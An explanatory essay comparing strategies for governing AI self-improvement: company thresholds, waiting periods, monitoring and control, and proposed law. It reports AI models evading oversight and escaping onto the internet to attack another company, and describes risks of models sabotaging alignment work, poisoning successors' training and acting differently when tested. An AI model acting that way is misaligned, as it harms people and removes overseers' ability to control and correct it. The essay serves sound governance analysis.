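# Managing AI that improves itself: thresholds, control, interpretability and prohibition compared

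## What recursive self-improvement is and how far it has gone

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then help to build still better ones. AI companies already work this way in part. Their models write much of the code and run many of the experiments behind the next model, while people choose the goals and judge the results. In full RSI, AI systems would design and train their successors with no human direction or understanding. Anthropic and OpenAI, both leading developers, have not reached full RSI but treat it as a real prospect. People who work on AI safety disagree about what companies and governments should do before it arrives.

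The idea dates from the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early.

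Good's reasoning starts from a machine that already outperforms people at everything. Today's companies have models that far exceed people at some parts of AI research and lag behind them at others. How close these companies are to Good's scenario therefore depends on which parts of the work their models do, and how well.

How far recursive self-improvement (RSI) has gone depends partly on what a company means by the term. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies count any contribution by AI to the improvement of models, while others count only a fully autonomous process. In the broad sense, RSI has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June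 2026) uses the narrow sense, reserving the term for a system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor. A claim that a company is "close to RSI" is therefore hard to interpret unless the company specifies which meaning it intends.

### The loop inside a company

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. To produce the next one, a company repeats much the same steps many times. Researchers choose a question, such as whether a new way of rewarding a model during training will make it more reliable on long tasks. They write code to try the idea and write evaluations, the tests that measure how a model performs. They run experiments and judge the results, since an apparent gain may come from a bug. The successful ideas go into a large training run, the computation that produces the new model.

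Then the company closes the loop by putting the new model to work internally on the next round, often before the public can use it. A failure at any one step can hold up all the others, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says of the company's own research.

Models can take over each step gradually. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, breaks AI research and development (R&D) into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. It rates each task from 0 to 5.

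| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | All of the task |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | The work, much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
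| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

An engineer who pastes in a few lines from a chatbot is near the bottom of this scale. One who states a goal, lets the model find a method and reviews the result is at level 4. Full RSI would require level 5 on every task involved in building a model, including choosing what to build. Epoch AI admits that the list is an imperfect guide to that endpoint. AI systems may not need some of the tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, and may make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

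### Coding

The June essay contains some of the most detailed public evidence on the loop. In May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent (a model that acts on a computer over many steps). If anything, the 80% figure is too low, because Anthropic cannot trace every line that Claude wrote and the remainder includes automatically generated files. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

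The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the essay Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021–2025, but 2024 is the better baseline because output per engineer was flat until the end of that year and was already climbing in 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, since it counts lines of code, not their quality.

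A March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams gave a lower number. The median answer was that the model Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was smaller, citing work on developers' tendency to overestimate such gains by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since offered an outside view of the acceleration.

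The evidence on the quality of the code is weaker. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but success was judged by another copy of Claude. Many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026, though they did not all agree. The counts of merged code are more reliable than these judgements, but they cover only one step of the loop.

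### Experiments and research judgement

Anthropic tests how well Claude runs experiments by repeating the same task with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks that its output is correct. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

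The size of the 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world gain. It does not show that Claude can make the training of a frontier model 52 times faster. The comparisons on identical code, between models a year apart and between a model and a person, are more informative. They show that Claude is now far better than a skilled person working for a day at improving something when the goal and the measure of success are both fixed.

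Research also requires people to decide what to try next, usually without such a measure. To test how well Claude makes these decisions, Anthropic took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that delayed the solution. Various Claude models were shown the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

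Anthropic selected those moments because the researcher had made a mistake, which favours the models. So the company ran the same test on 127 other moments, at which the researcher had already chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The low figure is some evidence that the judge does not simply favour suggestions from other models. Even if researchers chose badly at half of all such moments, which seems generous, combining the 64% and 20% rates would put the models ahead in only about two cases out of five. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so each win is a judgement about a plan. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative, because it compares models with each other on the same moments.

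Claude-powered agents have carried out a safety research project from hypotheses to results, though people chose the problem and how to score it.

### What people still do

Anthropic thinks people now supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method. They decide which problems matter and which results to trust, and they recognise dead ends. At OpenAI, people likewise set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. High-level planning remains a minimal share of OpenAI's agents' output. Between January and July 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours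 involved at least one human intervention.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, tried to measure AI's role in the company's AI R&D on a single scale. Using Epoch AI's levels and Anthropic's work records, including Slack messages, it estimated that Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from below 1% in February according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. People and Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it was at level 5, where a system would identify a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no person involved.

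The rise is steep, but the measure is new and Anthropic is assessing itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes the industry has no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risk. Anthropic plans to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company's models and processes.

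A sceptic can reply that the judgement humans still supply is what matters most, and that a model without it is a fast assistant that will never drive progress alone. Anthropic grants that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce such judgement. But it argues that breakthroughs come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude does best. This is a good reason to expect further acceleration with people in charge. It is much weaker evidence that full RSI is near, because models would then also have to choose the direction of research, and the 20% result suggests that good researchers still choose better.

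### Two dangers

Every strategy for managing RSI addresses one or both of two dangers. The first is that as models do more of the development work, new models may arrive faster than people can test and understand them. Anthropic already has a small version of this problem because its agents write so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. A company in that position can slow down or have its reviewers check less.

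Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts doubt that alignment work, which aims to make models follow human intentions, would speed up as much as everything else. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help with alignment too, but says that it cannot assume safety will keep pace and that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance, and that evidence on automated research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases.

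The second danger is that misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, passes from one generation to the next. A model that writes training code, prepares data or grades results helps shape its successor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of later systems. The process could also begin less dramatically. Anthropic describes a future in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

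Each danger makes the other worse. Faster progress leaves less time to find a misaligned model before it helps to train the next one. Tests may also miss the misalignment, because a model can recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently than it would in real use.

### The strategies

Under thresholds, a developer or a law sets in advance a level of capability or research speed at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. Under a waiting period, a company could not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones until a fixed time after training it. Monitoring and control measures are meant to keep a model safe to use even if it is misaligned. They include limiting its access, requiring approvals and having people or other models watch its actions and written reasoning. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations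 to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does, hoping to find misalignment that its behaviour does not reveal. Prohibition would outlaw full RSI, superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) or the research that leads to them. Between rival countries, it would depend on verification, which means ways for one party to check that another is following a rule or an agreement.

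## The case for staged thresholds

Staged thresholds work as if-then commitments. If a model reaches a named capability, the company must put particular safeguards in place or stop. Until then, it carries on as before.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the idea of staged thresholds to 2023, when METR proposed it and Anthropic adopted the first such policy. Twelve developers had such a policy by the time of METR's review. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

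Part of the appeal of staged thresholds is that they let a company put off strong security until the danger is close. Strong security around a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, slows research down because fewer people can work with the model and more changes need approval. A company that imposed it on a model that could only tidy up code would slow its research a lot for very little safety.

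Thresholds also let people who disagree about the danger agree on a rule before the evidence shows who is right. In the interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A sceptic can accept a halt at some extreme speed of progress because they expect never to reach it, while someone who fears an intelligence explosion gets a halt when it matters.

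Finally, rivals can copy a written threshold, which matters because a company that halts alone may lose its lead. GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in September 2026 that the companies' policies may eventually need to become mandatory standards, as Kumari reported in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.

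Staged thresholds depend on a company noticing that it has reached one while it can still act, and then keeping its promise. The three leading policies differ considerably on both points.

### Anthropic's line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has a single threshold for automated AI research. The company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automation.

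The policy sets three conditions for that acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and twice as fast as the fastest extended period of progress it has seen without them. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or computing power. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

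Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold "effective scaleup". A lab at double speed would then achieve an 81-fold (9 × 9) scaleup in one year. Making every researcher twice as productive might fall well short of that, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

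In July Anthropic also considered a case in which AI tools might make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, while the overall pace of progress stays flat because everything else has become harder. It decided that this would not meet the threshold, since the flat trend could well continue. That makes sense if the worry is runaway speed, but it is less reassuring about misalignment passing from one model to the next, because that risk depends on how much of the work the models do, regardless of the overall pace. The policy covers that risk under a separate threshold, for models with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage, and names heavy use inside AI companies as the most likely early case.

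Anthropic's plan at the automation threshold includes ambitious research on security and systematic assessments of its models' alignment. The company would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. It would also test its safeguards against misuse by attacking them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists that goal as completed in October 2026. Anthropic would publish Risk Reports, its regular assessments of the dangers its models pose, and have at least one outside party review them.

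Alongside this plan, Anthropic recommends a tougher standard for the whole industry. A developer should make a strong argument that even state-backed teams could not steal and misuse its models, that insiders up to the chief executive could not misuse them, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard unilaterally.

Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must hold back until it can make the strong argument. If it has strong evidence that all such competitors can make that argument, it must hold back until it matches their precautions. The policy requires no delay when several companies are close together and some are careless, which is when a binding rule would be most useful. Anthropic does say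 that it would strongly consider a pause even outside these two situations.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical level for self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have security controls that meet its High standard. The framework also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, but it sets no such condition for self-improvement.

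OpenAI's Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, which has two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. At either point, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet specified them in this version, so OpenAI itself would decide what standard it must meet to resume development.

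OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model may have reached a level. It can follow these tests with "deep dives", such as expert attacks on the model or studies by outside evaluators. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

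This text dates from April 2025. Its wording may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) also has two levels for AI research. "Acceleration level 1" applies once a model has helped to develop AI, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google does not quantify "substantially". "Automation level 1" applies when a model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. A model that could replace every researcher at four times the cost would therefore meet Anthropic's test of substitution but not Google's.

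Google uses early-warning tests, with alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches a given level. For AI research, it may also look at how much its own work has sped up. Google reasons that outsiders might try harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model in other fields, but are unlikely to try much harder than Google itself to use one for AI research.

Google recommends security level 3 for acceleration, on a scale that the research institute RAND devised for protecting model weights. For automation it recommends level 4, which adds measures such as isolating the weights and further hardening data centres, but it says the whole field must adopt this level together. A model at either capability level also needs a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google requires one before outside release and "high-risk" internal use,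 but not before further development.

Google also has a threshold below these two levels. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control. Google then starts periodic assessments of misalignment risk, which also cover high-risk internal use.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
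| Earlier line for AI research | None | High: a capable engineering assistant for every researcher | Acceleration: progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Main line | Models could replace all research staff, or progress doubles because of automation | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or fivefold speed for several months | Automation: models could replace any AI research team at similar cost |
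| Measurement | Company judgement about the overall rate of progress | Automated tests, deeper studies, judgement | Early-warning tests and internal data on research speed |
| Consequence at the main line | Security research, logging, alignment assessment, Risk Reports; delay only in some competitive situations | Halt until a Critical standard exists | Level 4 security recommended for the whole field; safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
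| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and an oversight trust if the case leans on rivals' risks | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

### A lab that speeds up

Suppose a lab needed twenty weeks for each new generation of models in 2024. OpenAI's example implies this pace, since it treats four weeks per generation as a fivefold speedup. The lab then automates much of its research until a generation takes ten weeks, and AI is clearly the cause.

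At this doubled speed, the lab has reached Anthropic's threshold if the trend points to further acceleration. It may have reached it earlier, because an expected doubling also counts. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, and it based that judgment on what it expected of future models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The lab would carry out the plan above and explain in its Risk Reports how far it met the industry standard. If the public version left out too much for readers to judge the risk, an outside reviewer would have to see a fuller one. The lab could continue at the same speed unless one of the clauses about competitors applied.

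Under OpenAI's framework, the same lab would probably be past High and would need strong security controls, but it would be well short of the lagging indicator for Critical. Google would have to decide whether twice the old pace is "substantially" faster. It surely is, so Google would then want level 3 security and a safety case before any high-risk internal use.

Now the lab reaches five times its 2024 speed, with a new generation every four weeks. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt once it has sustained that pace for "several months", or immediately if it has already built a superhuman research agent. Anthropic's policy has no further threshold, so the lab keeps the duties it acquired at double speed. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Google's automation level depends on whether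 models can replace research teams, so a lab that still relied on its people could run at five times its old pace without reaching it.

Anthropic's threshold therefore comes much earlier than OpenAI's, but it may never force a stop in a close race. OpenAI's does force a stop, though a great deal will have happened by then.

### Criticisms of the design

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that OpenAI would gain roughly three years of progress before it has to halt, if "several months" means six and the speed never rises above fivefold. Six months at five times the old pace comes to two and a half years, so the estimate is slightly high unless it includes progress on the way up to that speed. Even the lower figure would be a large gain before a halt. The critique also predicts that a lab at fivefold speed would soon reach ten or twenty times the old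 pace.

OpenAI's High level is meant to ensure that investments in safety and security are well under way before a model reaches Critical. OpenAI also says that a model it forecasts will reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development, so a good forecast could bring protection forward by months. But the framework does not specify those safeguards, and development halts only once one of the two indicators is met.

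Lowering the threshold to twofold speed would trigger the halt sooner but make it harder to tell when the threshold had been crossed. OpenAI defines neither a "generational improvement" nor "several months", and it gives no test for a superhuman research scientist. The critique cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly the algorithms for a model's initial training improve, which ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold spread. Companies have even less precise measures of later training, where many recent gains arose. With that much uncertainty, they could easily miss a doubling, although a lab comparing its own progress year to year would avoid some of the error.

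Anthropic has run into this problem repeatedly. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In April it clarified that "doubling" referred to progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. It revised the definition again in July, conceding that the threshold had been hard to put into practice. In November the company was considering a further change to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

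Frequent revision can keep definitions up to date, and one written in 2023 would have been a poor guide to 2026. Anthropic also publishes each change. But a company that can redefine a threshold as it gets close to crossing it has made a weaker commitment than the term "red line" implies.

The critique proposes a firmer threshold based on METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Development would halt when the horizon passed two months, about the time a good researcher working without AI needs to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. An independent body would do the evaluation. This rule is much easier to check, but it measures task length rather than the acceleration that people fear. Models might pass two months while a shortage of computing power still held research back. They might also speed research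 up enormously through many shorter tasks without reaching that threshold.

The same ambiguity has arisen in cybersecurity. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026).

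Such disputes matter more because the companies judge themselves. The critique notes that, in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked danger without an outside evaluator, while biology and cybersecurity each had several. Google's arrangements are even harder to assess from outside. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, calls the update's new governance section thin and finds limited external accountability.

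Anthropic comes closest to an answer. Its reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, its oversight trust must approve them, and they are free to publish their criticisms. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

All three policies also make some allowance for less careful rivals. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if that matches what others apply to similar models. Anthropic defends its change by arguing that if a responsible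 developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. This is a serious argument, but accepting it means giving up much of what made if-then commitments attractive, which was that developers would keep them even when doing so was hard.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

Many of these objections came up independently when Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers were split on red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

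Even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. This trade-off makes the time-horizon proposal awkward. A researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare", and some participants thought that enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. A former frontier-company researcher said that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work, and that one drawn too late would be useless when people needed it.

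Another former frontier-company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed line will sometimes stop the wrong thing, but I think this is a fair defence of crude rules because a company under commercial pressure finds it harder to argue for an exception to them.

Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. They suggested mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and more visibility into the models that companies use internally. Transparency would not by itself stop a dangerous acceleration, though, so a government that learned of one would still have to decide how to respond.

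The interviews are better evidence of why researchers hold these views than of how common the views are. The interviewers invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed are not a random sample. A single author grouped the themes, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews also took place before most of the policy changes of 2026.

### Internal use and the law

Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected companies to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal or government use. A threshold that applies only at public release would come too late, because the loop starts with internal use.

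California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the risks of using their models internally, including a model getting around oversight. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these internal-use risks to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. A developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

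SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and sets none for automated AI research. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A doubling of research speed would matter under the law only if it could lead to harm of that kind.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, covers internal use less directly. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and signatories agree to assess such risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Act's duties mainly concern models that a company places on the European market, and its preamble leaves room for an exemption when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes. A developer that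 never released its best research model could argue that the duties did not apply.

The companies keep separate documents for these legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match the California and EU rules, while its Preparedness Framework contains internal practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also has a compliance framework apart from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's most detailed promises about automated research are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which regulators have less power to enforce.

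## The case for a waiting period

A waiting period requires a company to keep each new frontier model out of its capabilities research for a fixed number of days after training ends. It applies to every round of self-improvement, whereas a threshold doesn't slow a lab until the lab crosses it and someone notices. Nobody has to judge whether research has doubled in speed or whether a model could replace an engineer to enforce a waiting period.

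Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* had already listed speed limits among the protections companies could write into their safety policies. Two essays by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought the idea to a much wider audience in autumn 2026.

### Why slow down now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the models. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Under the "pacing" he proposed, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

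Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so alignment researchers had little to study. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Amodei believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they spent one or two extra years on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. According to The Indian Express, he would also use the time for interpretability, longer testing and "operational excellence", which roughly means running a lab without careless mistakes.

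This argument depends on the assumption that careful work will solve the problem. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this but hardly argues for it. If alignment needs a scientific breakthrough that may take ten years, an extra year or two might change little.

### Evaluators first, then agreements

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR. They would have desks in the company's offices, badges, laptops and mostly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

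A waiting period would be very hard to enforce without evaluators who can read the company's logs. An outsider who sees only finished products cannot tell which model wrote a piece of training code, or when, but an evaluator might be able to find out from the logs.

Anthropic committed to this step immediately and OpenAI soon followed, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The companies have given less access than they promised. thezvi says that they have stopped short of full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers of the public report therefore have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

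Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected legal obstacles and wanted governments to help. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought companies could begin without new legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. They could start with something narrow, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and might eventually agree on a speed limit for RSI. Amodei says the steps don't have to happen strictly in this order. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, had earlier published a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that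 starting with domestic regulation may be better.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines possible US legislation. Summaries in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) fill in its five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
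2. Government agencies or licensed third parties must test advanced models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Embedded evaluators must have employee-like access to frontier companies.
4. A speed limit, probably in the form of a waiting period, must prevent full RSI.
5. Capabilities may advance only as safeguards improve. The government can block the training or use of a model that passes certain capability limits without matching progress on safety and security.

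The fifth principle is a threshold, so Amodei is proposing a waiting period in addition to thresholds. With only a 90-day wait, a company could use a dangerous model to develop its successor on day 91. Without the wait, it could go through several generations very quickly before anyone established that it had crossed the threshold.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

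Anthropic had been promoting a weaker bill in Congress a few weeks earlier. Under that draft, which leaked in October, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model. According to Tech Trenches, the department would have had to convince a federal judge of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that language. The November principles are much stronger, but the speed limit still has no bill text or sponsor.

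### How the wait would work

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei describes RSI as a spectrum. The spectrum runs from routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data, to full RSI, which he thinks no company should attempt. He uses the waiting period to draw a line between them. Companies could keep using AI in their research, but they could not put a brand-new model straight to work on the next one.

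Suppose a company finishes training a frontier model on 1 March. If the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, the company would have to wait until 30 April under a 60-day rule, or until 30 May under a 90-day rule. A minor update to an existing model would not trigger a wait.

During the wait, nobody could use the new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Researchers could not use it to write training code for its successor, run experiments on better training methods or produce training data. They could still do all of that with older models. They could also test the new model's alignment and attack its safeguards, because those activities do not add to capabilities. Anthropic's voluntary version exempts alignment, security and other safety work.

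When the wait ends, the model can join the research unless a qualified government agency has extended the period. Amodei would let the agency extend it "substantially" beyond the initial 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Like the rod, the wait keeps the process from running away, and it gives people time to study each model before that model helps build another.

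A law would have to settle some awkward cases. Research that makes a model more reliable on long tasks could count as safety work, and it would also make the model a better researcher. A company might improve its models in many steps, each too small to trigger the waiting period. The law would also need to define the end of training, since a company can use an early version of a model while training continues. Embedded evaluators could judge individual cases, but they would need clear definitions.

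### How much time a wait buys

The effect depends on how long a generation takes. If a lab needs 90 days of work for each new model and stops all capabilities research during the wait, a 14-day wait stretches the cycle from 90 days to 104, an increase of about 16%. A 90-day wait doubles it to 180 days. The proportion rises as the loop gets faster:

| Work needed for one generation | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
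|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days (+8%) | 240 days (+33%) | 270 days (+50%) |
| 90 days | 104 days (+16%) | 150 days (+67%) | 180 days (+100%) |
| 30 days | 44 days (+47%) | 90 days (+200%) | 120 days (+300%) |

These figures are upper limits, because research can continue with older models during the wait. If research with the older models runs at a fraction *s* of its speed with the new one, a wait of *w* days adds (1 − *s*) × *w* days to the cycle. At half speed, a 90-day wait adds 45 days and a 14-day wait adds seven.

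The actual delay today would probably be even shorter. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that the company's use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. On those figures, a lab that lost all of that AI contribution would still work at about 60% of its current speed. Using its previous model instead would slow it much less, so a 90-day wait would add fewer than 36 days to the cycle.

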